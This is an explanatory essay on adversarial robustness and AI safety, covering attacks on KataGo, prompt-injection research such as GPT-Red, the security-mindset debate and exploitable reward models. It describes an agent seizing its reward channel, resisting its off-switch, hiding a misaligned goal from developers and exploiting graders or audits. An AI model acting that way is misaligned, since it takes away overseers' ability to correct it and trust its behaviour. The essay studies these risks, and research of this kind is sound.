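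Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly. They attacked later versions of KataGo, after its developer had spent a year or more adding such positions. They ran nine rounds of adversarial training themselves, alternately training KataGo to beat the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the latest KataGo. They also built a Go program on a *vision transformer*, a different design of neural network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that the old design might judge groups of stones too locally. The new program reached roughly the level of top human players when given enough search.

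Each repair failed against at least one newly trained attacker.

| Repair | Program's search per move | New attacker's wins | Attacker's training computation, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's patch, December 2023 | 512 visits | 91% | 6% |
| Developer's patch, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | 65,536 visits | 42% | 26% |
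| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 visits | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% | 467% |

The attacker in the first row found a new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and cannot safely recover. All the others used a version of the ring. The percentage in the last row is large because the researchers trained the vision transformer only briefly. That result shows that the weakness remained after a change of design, but not that exploiting the new program took little compute.

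The repairs did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation, which led Tseng and colleagues to suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But over their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. The resulting program was also worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the version of KataGo it started from.

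Tseng and colleagues propose calling a system *human-robust* if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill could take over and consistently, knowingly do substantially better. None of the repaired Go programs met this standard, because an amateur can see the ring attack coming and stop it practically every time.

The Go results show that superhuman ability does not always bring robustness, but they are weaker evidence about AI in general. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play may be the cause, because a program that plays only against itself has little incentive to explore unusual positions. Language models learn differently and from far more varied material.

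### Larger models and longer thinking

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, or individual weights. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email was spam, and the attacks added a short string of text to the input. Size alone made models harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When models judged film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a Pythia model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool.

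Adversarial training worked much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attacker's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. After training against strings at the end of the input, larger models resisted strings placed slightly earlier fairly well, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

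Howe and colleagues then asked who wins if both sides keep spending. Let D be the computation that a defender spends on adversarial training, and A the computation that an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate. Their results fit roughly the form

A = k × Dˢ,

where s is less than 1 at every model size they tested. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who quadrupled D would only double the attacker's costs. Attackers therefore gain when both sides double their spending on the same model. But the whole curve moves in the defender's favour as models grow, so defenders could eventually come out ahead if that trend continues.

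These results and the Go results come from overlapping teams; Adam Gleave and Tom Tseng co-wrote all three papers. Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI, which was testing its own models. Zaremba and colleagues studied o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reason at length before answering, and varied how much computation they spent on reasoning. The researchers did not adversarially train the models for the tasks or give them information about the attacks.

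When a task had a clear right answer, such as an arithmetic problem with misleading text inserted, more reasoning usually drove the attacker's success rate towards zero. With more reasoning, instructions planted on a web page also stopped working in most settings. In a separate test, 40 people tried to get forbidden answers from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three middle levels differed little from each other. More reasoning did not help much where the rules were vague, because attackers could word requests in ways the rules did not clearly forbid. Zaremba and colleagues also found an attack that works by getting the model to think less.

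Search in Go is also a kind of extra thinking, but giving KataGo about 2,400 times as much search reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. In language models, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller, open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but found that it makes them less robust if the intermediate steps are exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for instance because of adversarial training. If so, longer thinking makes separate work on robustness more effective but does not replace it.

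*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models and found that a tenfold increase in model size reduced attack success by 13.4% on average, against 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. But the attacks were changes such as random noise, masks and different artistic styles, so the results measure how well a model tolerates unusual images more than how well it resists an attacker searching for the image it handles worst.

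### The position in 2026

The link between capability and robustness is easier to see in recent models, but it is still loose. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of a large public competition to attack AI agents, found little or no consistent correlation between the two. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested how much the performance of ten newer models fell when their interactions with their environment were disturbed. The three most capable models' performance fell less than half as much as the others' on average, but the overall correlation was not statistically significant. Two DeepSeek models with almost identical capability scores differed more than tenfold on one benchmark.

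Results for other kinds of system are also mixed. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) examined how 21 language models learn a task from examples in the prompt when an attacker has corrupted some of the material. Among models that could do the task, those with greater capacity generally tolerated more corruption. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examined models that score other models' answers. The middle of three sizes was generally the most robust, and one attack worked better as the models got larger.

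*CAVEAT* (2026) shows the clearest improvement. It tests AI agents that shop in simulated stores that try to steer them away from the best purchase. With little reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol made it 51.7% of the time. More reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 90.0% but GPT-5.5 only to about 50%, with no improvement between medium and high reasoning effort for GPT-5.5. The models still did worse than on the same decisions without the steering.

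OpenAI has also been working on robustness directly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find *prompt injections*, text planted in material that an AI system reads, which the system then obeys as instructions. The method resembles the nine rounds of Go training, but on a vast scale. The attacker earns a reward when an attack works, and a varied group of defending models, which train at the same time, earn rewards for resisting attacks and finishing their original tasks. OpenAI has used successive attackers in training each of its main models since GPT-5.2, including both of the models that improved in the shopping test. That training, as well as general capability, may account for part of the gain, although steering by a shop is not the same thing as prompt injection.

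OpenAI says that this is the largest documented safety training run for a language model and that GPT-5.6 is its model most robust to prompt injections so far. But Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". Their work also shows that capability helps attackers. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that expert humans routinely outdid automated attacks on language models, but GPT-Red has since found more successful attacks than human testers did on scenarios from a 2025 competition.

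Greater capability alone has therefore not made models robust. More capable models often resist attacks better and seem to learn more from adversarial training, but developers still have to do that training. They also have to measure each system's robustness, because capability scores predict it poorly.

### Attackers without a motive

This research is relevant to safety only if the attackers in it resemble real ones. Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that much of the work on adversarial examples assumed attackers with no realistic motive or constraint. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover the sign with a bag instead of calculating an invisible change to the pixels. Few real attackers can see a model's weights or alter every pixel that reaches it.

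Carlini concedes much of this. He says of the guacamole picture, "This is not a real threat", and accepts that the problem his field set itself may have been too hard. His defence is that an attacker gives a good estimate of the worst case. If somebody trying to make a model fail cannot do it, chance is unlikely to do it either. That is a sound reason to value robustness where researchers can achieve it. But when an attacker with unlimited control over the pixels succeeds, the model may still work in ordinary use, because the damaging inputs may never turn up there.

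The objection also means that a classifier that passes the standard test may be less safe than its score suggests. FAR.AI's post cites the same paper on the many options that real attackers have but the standard tests leave out, such as rotating an image, sticking a patch on an object, or picking natural photographs that happen to confuse the model. Defences against one kind of change can also weaken a model against another.

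The objection has much less force against the Go experiments, because the attacker made only legal moves and a person could carry out the attack from memory on a public server. Newer tests of language models also use more plausible attackers. A shop has an obvious motive to steer a customer's agent, and GPT-Red is allowed to alter only one tool's response or a few unprotected files, which is roughly what an outsider might control.

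People use KataGo to practise Go and analyse games, and the worst an attacker can do with the ring trick is win, so the program is insecure but safe in that use. The claim that no insecure system is safe is therefore false if read literally. It needs to be limited to systems whose failures could do serious damage, such as the trading systems and autonomous vehicles that Wang and colleagues mention.

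## Treating the AI itself as the adversary, from the mid-2010s

In the Go experiments, the attacker and its target were separate programs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had argued years earlier that a sufficiently capable AI system could itself attack its developers' precautions. He and others wanted AI researchers to learn what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the *security mindset*, the habit of asking how something could fail and how somebody might make it fail.

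Schneier's example is SmartWater, a liquid with a code unique to its owner. People are supposed to paint it on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a website that carried much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment, recommends the same kind of thinking to people who choose goals for AI systems. Before they trust a goal, they should look for ways of meeting it that would score better than the one they had in mind.

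### An agent that seizes its reward

The article's main example is AIXI, a mathematical design for a general agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition is exact enough to work out what it would do. The agent receives a numerical reward through a channel something like a webcam, and it chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Hutter imagined that the agent's makers would control the channel and so train it to do what they wanted.

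Nick Hay, a student of Hutter's, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking the channel away from them. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 at each step and that an obedient agent would earn 0.8 per step on average. An agent that seized the channel could give itself 1 at every step from then on. Let p be its chance of succeeding, and suppose that it earns nothing if it fails. Ignoring the time that the attempt takes, over T steps

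obeying is worth 0.8 × T,

seizing the channel is worth p × T.

The agent obeys while p is below 0.8 and attacks once p is above it. Its goal stays the same as its ability grows. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why good behaviour from a weak version of an agent may be weak evidence of how a strong version will behave.

According to Arbital, this is not a malfunction, because AIXI would be doing exactly what its definition specifies. That exact definition is also why the example persuaded people. Someone who makes a vague proposal can respond to a flaw by saying he meant something else, but Hutter's design was too precise for that.

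A second example involves no struggle over a reward channel. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, once suggested that an AI system whose goal was to compress its sensory data would do science and make art, since both reveal patterns. Both do, but the system could score far higher by setting up machines that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key. Each encrypted string looks random until the key arrives, then compresses to almost nothing. Arbital suggests that Schmidhuber may have been reluctant to search for an option that scored so much better, by his own criterion, than the activities he valued.

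### One design that works, or one that survives every attack

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Yudkowsky between a security professional and a philanthropist, puts numbers on the difference between accident and search. A program that reads one kilobyte at a time has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of these make it misbehave and that it reads a billion inputs per second. If the inputs arrive at random, the average wait for a failure is

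10²⁴⁰⁰ ÷ (10¹⁰⁰ × 10⁹) = 10²²⁹¹ seconds.

The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. Someone who understands the program, on the other hand, might find a bad input quickly.

The security professional in the dialogue says that "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". Any process that selects strongly for some outcome can push a system into states that its designers never pictured. An AI system that searches through possible plans is such a process, whether or not it is hostile to its designers.

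Arbital also describes the difference in terms borrowed from logic, though only as a metaphor. In ordinary engineering, the claim to establish is

there is a design d such that d works.

In security, it is

there is a design d such that, for every attack a, d withstands a.

Logicians call the claim that some bridge design stands up a Σ₁ statement, and an engineer can settle it by finding such a design. The claim that some design withstands every attack is a Σ₂ statement. Someone could already have the right design and not know it, because no number of failed attacks shows that the next one will fail. This makes security harder to achieve and confirm.

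The contrast slightly oversimplifies bridge-building. A bridge has to stand up under every load it will meet, so the first statement also implies an "every". But engineers can set bounds on traffic and wind loads in advance, and wind doesn't target the weakest joint as an adversary would.

The choice of a goal has the second form even when nobody is attacking. A designer who predicts that an AI system will respond to a goal by taking action x is claiming that, for every other available action y,

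score(y) ≤ score(x).

Overlooking a single action with a higher score makes the prediction wrong, because a good enough optimiser will find that action. Hutter and Schmidhuber each overlooked one. This is the best reason to take the comparison with security seriously, and it doesn't assume the AI system is hostile.

### Removing assumptions

The dialogue divides the security mindset into two skills. *Ordinary paranoia* means imagining attacks and blocking each one. *Deep security* means designing a system so that its safety depends on as few assumptions as possible.

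Suppose a computer keeps its users' passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key elsewhere on the disk. A colleague might then encrypt that key and hide a second one, and so on up to seven. The extra keys add very little, because someone who can read the disk directly can probably read all seven. A third protection layer on a compromised plant network fails for the same reason. The deeper solution is to keep no passwords in the file and store only a *hash* of each one, the output of a function that nobody can practically reverse. When a user types a password, the computer applies the same function to it and compares the result with the stored hash.

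Yudkowsky applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He once proposed measuring how fast such a system was improving, in case a breakthrough came overnight with nobody watching. His listener thought such a fast gain was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess how fast it would be. The system could suspend itself after a set amount of improvement until a programmer had checked it, which would work whether the improvement took a year or a millisecond.

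Proofs also help, but only as far as they describe what an attacker can observe. An example on Arbital describes a builder who guards a 20-character password with a fortress, an isolated power supply and a mathematical proof that the program only ever replies "Yep" or "Nope". The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover the timing of the replies. The program checks one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes very slightly longer to reject a guess that begins correctly. With 95 possible characters in each position, there are 95²⁰ passwords, or about 4 × 10³⁹, but an attacker who can time the replies needs at most 20 × 95, or 1,900, different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out network delays.

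Few developers would write a word processor to this standard, and Arbital does not say they should. MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to the dialogue, expresses the most concern about systems so new that their builders cannot look up how others have protected similar ones.

### The non-adversarial principle

Arbital nonetheless rejects the plan of building defences strong enough to hold a hostile superintelligence, a system far more capable than people. It adapts a remark by Schneier to distinguish security that keeps out a little brother, security that keeps out major governments, and security that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. It concludes that the last is out of reach, and that people who did achieve it would have great difficulty knowing that they had.

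Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* proposes designing an AGI so that it never comes into conflict with its human operators. Developers should first ask how to make a system that wants its off-switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. They should keep an unfinished system off the internet, but should not depend on the air gap for safety. Nuclear power stations similarly have containment buildings in case the core melts down, but their operators do not plan on a meltdown.

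The reasoning is that if a system searches for a way out, developers who expect it to find none are relying on having thought of every route. Arbital mentions that a computer's memory accesses can produce signals on mobile-phone frequencies, which few people building an air gap would have considered. Developers don't have to anticipate such routes if the system never looks for a way out. Arbital's check for this is the *Omni Test*, which a system fails if suddenly knowing everything and being able to do anything would lead it to do harm. AIXI fails because it always takes the channel when p = 1.

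This changes the claim that safety requires security. The original claim was that an AI system is safe only if people can withstand it, which would make a safe superintelligence impossible if nobody can withstand a hostile one. The revised claim is that developers must avoid building an attacker, with containment as a precaution against mistakes. Developers now use the security mindset to look for ways a proposed design could turn into an attacker. If they build a system that doesn't become one, they won't have to outwit it afterwards.

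The principle is much easier to state than to follow, and Arbital calls implementing it a major open problem. An agent whose task is to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stop people from using the off-switch. If its developers make it want the switch to exist, it will still want nobody to press it. If they make it want people to press the switch whenever they wish to, it gains by changing what people wish. If they make it want to shut down once someone has pressed the switch, it can first build a second agent to fetch the coffee.

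A critic of Arbital's article complained that it treated two problems as one. In the first, developers optimise a system for some goal and regret getting what they asked for, as in the AIXI example. In the second, they optimise for one goal and get a system that pursues another. The critic accepted that both were real but thought the article had not shown why the second resembled working against an intelligent enemy. Yudkowsky replied that an advanced system with the wrong goal might deliberately pretend to have the right one. Developers who had fixed every difference they could see would then be like programmers who had fixed every security hole they knew about.

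That reply partly supports the resemblance, but it also reveals an extra premise. AIXI pursues reward because Hutter defined it that way, whereas a trained system will deceive its developers only if training has given it a goal of its own and enough understanding to conceal that goal.

The critic also objected to researchers' priorities, arguing that some approaches to controlling AI would fail anyway, for instance because they made systems a hundred times as expensive to run. The critic suggested that researchers might do better to find approaches that could work at all and harden them later, and guessed that this would have been sensible in the early days of cryptography. This is good advice if there will be time to harden them.

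### Pace and Shah on useful and secure systems

The main issue in a 2019 exchange was whether there would be time. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had argued that people build useful things by understanding them and putting the parts together deliberately, so research into how AI systems work was good on the whole, even if it brought AGI sooner. Pace replied in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that this holds only when nothing much more powerful is trying to exploit what people build. Unlike a badly built bridge, a badly built AGI might look for the flaws in its own construction and hide them until it could use them.

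Pace illustrated the point with an analogy to prisoners who do maintenance work. If the guards start watching office block 17, they can reward good work there and punish plotting, and the prison gets more useful labour. But prisoners who were digging a tunnel in block 17 will now dig it in block 18. Similarly, better inspection tools could make AI systems more useful without making them more secure. Shah himself added that developers who use such tools during training will select for systems whose bad reasoning the tools cannot detect.

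Pace also disagreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had written that any competent developer would have a way of adding terms to a system's objective to prevent unforeseen bad behaviour. Pace thought this reasonable for ordinary faults, which can be repaired once someone notices them. But an intruder who breaks into a government computer is already acting against its owners by the time they notice.

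Shah agreed that a system facing a powerful adversary needs security. In the discussion of *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, he said developers could avoid creating the adversary, and "if that never happens then you never need the security." They might, for example, solve alignment for systems slightly more intelligent than people and use those systems to help design the next ones. Or people might grow more capable along with their AI systems, so that no system was far ahead of them. If neither seemed possible, people could agree not to build such systems.

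Shah admitted that any such plan requires some security-like thinking, because developers who hope to detect a hostile system as it emerges need great confidence in their detector. But at that stage nothing powerful is working against the detector. A system turns hostile through something like a random failure and resists correction only afterwards. He concluded that developers need very low failure rates in the absence of an adversary.

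Suppose that one hostile system is enough for disaster and that failures are independent. If each training run has a 1% chance of producing such a system, developers have about a 37% chance of getting through 100 runs without one. If the chance per run is 0.01%, they have about a 99% chance. Shah's standard is less demanding than surviving every attack, because nobody chooses which run fails, but it may be no easier to verify. By the rule Uesato and colleagues gave for random testing, confirming the 0.01% rate would take at least 10,000 training runs, and nobody trains the largest models that many times.

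A defender of MIRI's position pointed out in the same discussion that the institute did not expect to fight hostile AI either. Nate Soares of MIRI had called outwitting arbitrarily intelligent adversaries "a losing game". He justified the comparison with security by arguing that powerful searches end up at extreme cases, because objectives often reach their maximum there, and that designers seldom picture such cases. Shah said this helped him understand MIRI's position, and that he had been responding to the arguments in Pace's post.

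Shah and Yudkowsky still disagreed on two points. Shah expected AI to improve gradually, though he said his views would change radically if he came to expect a sudden jump. Yudkowsky thought AGI might gain power very quickly, within a year or less. He also wanted designs that would be safe however quickly AGI gained power. Shah agreed that such designs would be better if they took no extra work, but he thought they would take much more time and effort, which might not be available.

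Shah also doubted that real systems would resemble AIXI. An AI system that ruthlessly pursued one explicit goal, he argued, would keep violating common sense and prove useless long before it became dangerous. He expected successful systems to be uncertain about their goals and to learn caution from human conventions, both of which would steer them away from extremes. He also hoped that smaller accidents would show developers the paths they had not foreseen. A system that waits until p is high enough would give no such warning, so his hope depends on failures that are clumsy or premature.

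### Pope's objection

In 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 5%, objected to the comparison with computer security. He thought machine learning was as different from older fields as quantum mechanics is from bouncing balls, and he saw no reason why security intuitions should apply to it. He added that they would be terrible guidance for raising children, the closest familiar case of giving good values to an intelligent being.

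Pope's main argument was that training involves no attacker. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent does not adapt to defeat a training method, so Pope considered a method that gives an AI system good values 99% of the time very close to a full solution. He accepted that users attack models after deployment, but observed that ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak itself.

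He also rejected extending the argument about AIXI to trained systems. He thought that training a network to do something well doesn't usually make the network want to do it. Water runs downhill, but it doesn't dig out lake beds to get lower. Similarly, language models learn to predict text, but when a prompt gives them a chance to influence their future training data, they don't simply pick the text that is easiest to predict.

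One critic answered that training may produce a system that reasons against its designers, even though the training process itself does not. Training searches for a program that scores well on a chosen measure and dataset. If most measures would lead to a misaligned system, the critic argued, designers need the security mindset to choose a good measure before training starts. Pope replied that the mathematics governing training is still not an adversary, and that developers had made enormous progress in getting models to generalise as intended. He agreed that the security mindset would be appropriate once somebody had created a misaligned AI.

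Pope and Yudkowsky disagreed about less than their argument suggested. Pope said that he, like Yudkowsky, wanted to avoid creating a hostile intelligence in the first place. They disagreed about how often training would create one.

Pope is right about adaptation, but a method that works 99% of the time is less reliable than he suggests, because it would probably fail at least once in 100 independent uses. That is tolerable if the other 99 systems and their operators can contain the failure, but not if a single failure is enough to cause a disaster.

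The helper systems used in training are also vulnerable even without an attacker. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* notes that a main system has more incentive to exploit a helper when the helper's output is the main system's training signal.

A later post, *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, renewed Pope's objection. One reply was that current systems are safe only because they are weak. The post's author answered that the mindset fails for deeper reasons, and that greater capability might even make it look worse. Observing weak systems cannot settle this, since an agent with p at 0.7 obeys just as an aligned one would. This is also a problem for people who expect such agents, because a theory that predicts good behaviour until it is too late is not supported by good behaviour. They need other evidence that training produces such agents.

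### The parts of the analogy that survive

The claim about search is the strongest part of the analogy. It requires only an optimiser and a flawed goal or scoring system, so it applies even when the AI is not hostile. In the later Go attacks, a search found weaknesses that years of ordinary play had missed. The advice to remove assumptions also applies to AI, although removing each one takes time, and a developer might reasonably keep those that are easy to check.

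The demand that a design survive every attack carries over only where something is choosing the attacks. This is true of a deployed model with hostile users, and it would be true of a misaligned system clever enough to work against its overseers. It is not true of training in general, where a low average failure rate counts for much more than it would against an attacker. (Whether an agent's own values or only its overseers must be robust is a separate dispute.)

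Developers cannot always tell whether a system has a hidden goal, because a system with one might perform just as well on every test they gave it. If they knew that it had none, they could rely on its average performance. This uncertainty is a reason to keep the air gap and the off-switch even in a design that should never need them, as Arbital recommends.

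## Whether an aligned AI must withstand attack, from 2022

To avoid building a hostile AI system, developers must train one that shares their aims, and they usually need other AI systems to do so. People cannot grade millions of answers by hand, so a developer may train a second model to imitate their judgements and grade for them. From 2022, alignment researchers argued about what would happen if the grader were as easy to fool as an image classifier or a Go program. They also argued about whether an agent working alone would exploit errors in its own values.

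### Helpers that reward the wrong answers

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* argues in four steps that exploitable helpers would undermine many plans for alignment.

1. Most plans rely on a helper system to train or check the main system.
2. Helpers, like other machine learning systems, badly misjudge some inputs.
3. Training pushes the main system towards whatever the helper approves.
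4. Where the helper approves of something harmful, training therefore teaches the main system to do it.

The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the main system to earn higher scores from the reward model. The score of an answer y is

score(y) = quality(y) + error(y),

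where quality is the score that people would give after careful thought. Training raises the total and cannot tell the two terms apart. If the errors are small and scattered, most of the gain will come from quality. If one kind of answer has a large positive error, the main system will learn to give that kind of answer.

By the time FAR.AI published its post in 2023, AI systems had already learned to exploit errors in how they were judged during training. Reward models gave high scores to gibberish, so developers added a penalty that keeps the system being trained close to the model it started from. In another case, a system learned to fool its human judges by appearing to grasp an object without grasping it. Finding such errors doesn't require great intelligence, since even the program that beat KataGo began by playing at random.

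FAR.AI's post rates five approaches by the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. The ratings are subjective.

| Approach | How it works | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | The helper predicts human ratings, and the main system trains on its predictions | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Helpers assist people in judging work that is too hard to judge alone, for instance by debating | Medium | High | High |
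| Imitation learning | The main system copies recorded demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification | A model trained by imitation consults copies of itself, and the main system learns from the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | The helper looks for faults in the main system's behaviour or weights | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

With imitation, the main system gains little by fooling anyone, but it reaches only roughly human performance. In iterated amplification, the model has an incentive not to give its copies questions that would make them fail. It also has unusually good information about its own weaknesses. One corrupted answer could spread to all the answers that depend on it.

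Auditing tools look safer because the main system earns no reward for passing. However, a developer who has spent a fortune on a system will probably not scrap it after one failed audit, and will adjust the training and try again. Suppose that an audit misses a misaligned system 5% of the time, and that each adjustment leaves the system misaligned but gives the audit a fresh, independent chance of missing it. After 20 attempts, the probability that a misaligned system has passed is

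1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The retries select for systems that fool the audit, even though no system has tried to. Papernot and colleagues found a similar problem with image classifiers in 2017. Training against small changes to images could produce networks that withstood the usual attacks but still failed on adversarial examples made for other networks. These networks had become better at passing the test but not much more robust.

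### How much human feedback can correct

In the discussion of the post, one critic denied that ordinary training on human feedback needs a robust reward model. If the main system finds a bad answer that the reward model rates highly, people will mark it down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. The reward model only has to be accurate about the answers that the main system currently gives. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more human ratings. The critic added that larger models seemed to need fewer ratings, and that a newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

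One of the post's writers partly agreed but thought this could take an enormous number of extra ratings. If each correction fixes only one exploit, people may have to correct nearly every exploit separately. Deliberate adversarial training had left models vulnerable, and he saw no reason to expect accidental adversarial training to do better. He was most worried about a harmless model that needs much more training to outperform people. Human ratings would be too expensive for that much training, so developers would rely on the reward model instead, and the main system would exploit it.

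The critic's argument holds for work that people can check. It fails when the main system fools the people too, and the critic agreed that human judges would have to withstand the AI's attempts to mislead them. FAR.AI's argument is therefore strongest for tasks that are too hard for people to judge, which are also the tasks where developers most need helpers.

### Before, after or never

Whether helpers are still exploitable matters most around the arrival of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. FAR.AI's post gives a 20% probability that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before then, 45% that they will solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never will. These estimates imply an 80% chance that developers will have to align the first transformative systems using helpers that those systems can exploit.

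The 20% is based partly on the hope of an unexpected insight and partly on gradual progress. If progress is gradual, early systems will still be vulnerable, but mostly while people can check the systems' work by hand.

The case for a later solution is mainly economic. Once much of the world's income depends on vulnerable AI systems, companies and governments will spend far more on protecting them, and AI may make the research cheaper. The post compares the problem with cryptography, where codebreakers and codemakers were evenly matched for decades. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor, introduced in 2001, is still thought secure in practice. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because cryptographers, unlike AI developers, can define exactly what counts as a failure.

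Developers would still have to get through the period before the solution is found. They could train a vulnerable system on an isolated network to protect it from outsiders, but its helpers would still be exposed to the system.

A permanent failure is plausible because attackers improve along with defenders. Even human intelligence has not stopped cults from persuading members to give up their possessions and sometimes their lives. Perfect robustness is possible in narrow settings such as noughts and crosses, where a program can examine every line of play. Vassilev (2026), of the US standards agency NIST, has since published a proof that the agency presents as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. FAR.AI's post had also suggested detecting exploitation and learning from it while a system runs, but warned that an attacker could then influence what the system learns.

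If nobody can make AI systems robust, their owners might rely on deterrence, as states do. The post considers this unstable because victims of a cyberattack often cannot tell who attacked them. AI systems might instead agree to modify themselves so they could not attack one another, but each would have to verify that the others had done so. Or one system might gain a large enough lead to defend itself against the rest, which would concentrate power dangerously.

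These odds date from March 2023. OpenAI has since made its models much harder to attack, but in 2026 Wallace and colleagues still described robustness as far from solved. Together, these developments don't justify moving much of the 45% to either side.

### Good intentions and bad inputs

FAR.AI is less worried about attacks on a main system that is already aligned, partly because a capable enough system might repair itself. The post gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 1 point for arriving, loses 10 for crashing and, because of a flaw in its reward, earns 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to delay the passengers but couldn't use this flaw to make the car crash, so the car is exploitable without being very dangerous.

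The example works because the flaw affects only something trivial. The same post says that good intentions are not enough if an attacker can trick a highly capable system into acting against people's interests, and that such a system would attract attackers with the resources of a state. It also says that an exploitable system might fail to restrain hostile ones. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a short forum post, similarly argues that shared values may not matter if a model can misbehave erratically and people rely on it heavily enough.

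West and Aydin (2024) propose an "AI alignment paradox", in which aligning a model better with human values can make it easier for adversaries to misalign. For example, if a model distinguishes sharply between good and bad behaviour, someone who can alter its internal signals may see more clearly how to change them to make it behave badly. They sketch three ways this could happen to language models, but they do not measure how common it is.

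### Whether a planner attacks its own values

Some other researchers conclude that an agent's values must withstand attack from its own planning. Suppose an agent is meant to make diamonds. One part proposes plans, another predicts their results, and a *value function* scores each result. The value function mistakenly gives high scores to fake diamonds too, which cost far less to make. If the agent always carries out the plan with the highest score, it will make fakes as soon as it thinks of them.

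The danger depends heavily on how the agent searches. Suppose that one proposed plan in a billion fools the value function so badly that it outscores every honest plan. If the agent draws n plans at random and carries out the best, the probability that it picks a fooling plan is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ.

| Plans compared per decision | Chance of picking a fooling plan | Expected number in a million decisions |
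|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 10 million | about 1% | about 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 63% | about 632,000 |

An agent that picks the best of 10,000 plans would be fooled about once in 100,000 decisions. A search guided by the scores could find a fooling plan much faster. If it could use the scores to rule out nine-tenths of the remaining plans at each step, it would narrow a billion plans to a single plan in nine steps. But if the scores contained no information about where the fooling plan was, guiding the search by them would not help.

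Smaller errors are less worrying. Suppose that all the plans are equally good and the value function's errors are normally distributed. The top-scoring of 10,000 plans will then be overrated by about 3.9 standard deviations on average, and the top-scoring of a billion by about 6.1. Comparing 100,000 times as many plans makes the error only about 60% larger. Heavy search is therefore most dangerous when rare plans have enormous errors.

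Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts that an agent built to maximise an evaluator's score will exploit the evaluator, and considers such designs hopeless. But he denies that an AI system has to work this way. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". He argues that an agent meant to make diamonds does not care about diamonds at all if it cares only about its score.

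Turner and Garrett Baker illustrated the difference with two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares only about how highly she would rate his behaviour, while the other cares about working hard. They behave alike until the first child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and rates him more highly when he spends time near the teacher. As he gets cleverer, he finds better ways to raise her rating. The second child may discover the same weakness in his mother's judgement, but he has no reason to exploit it.

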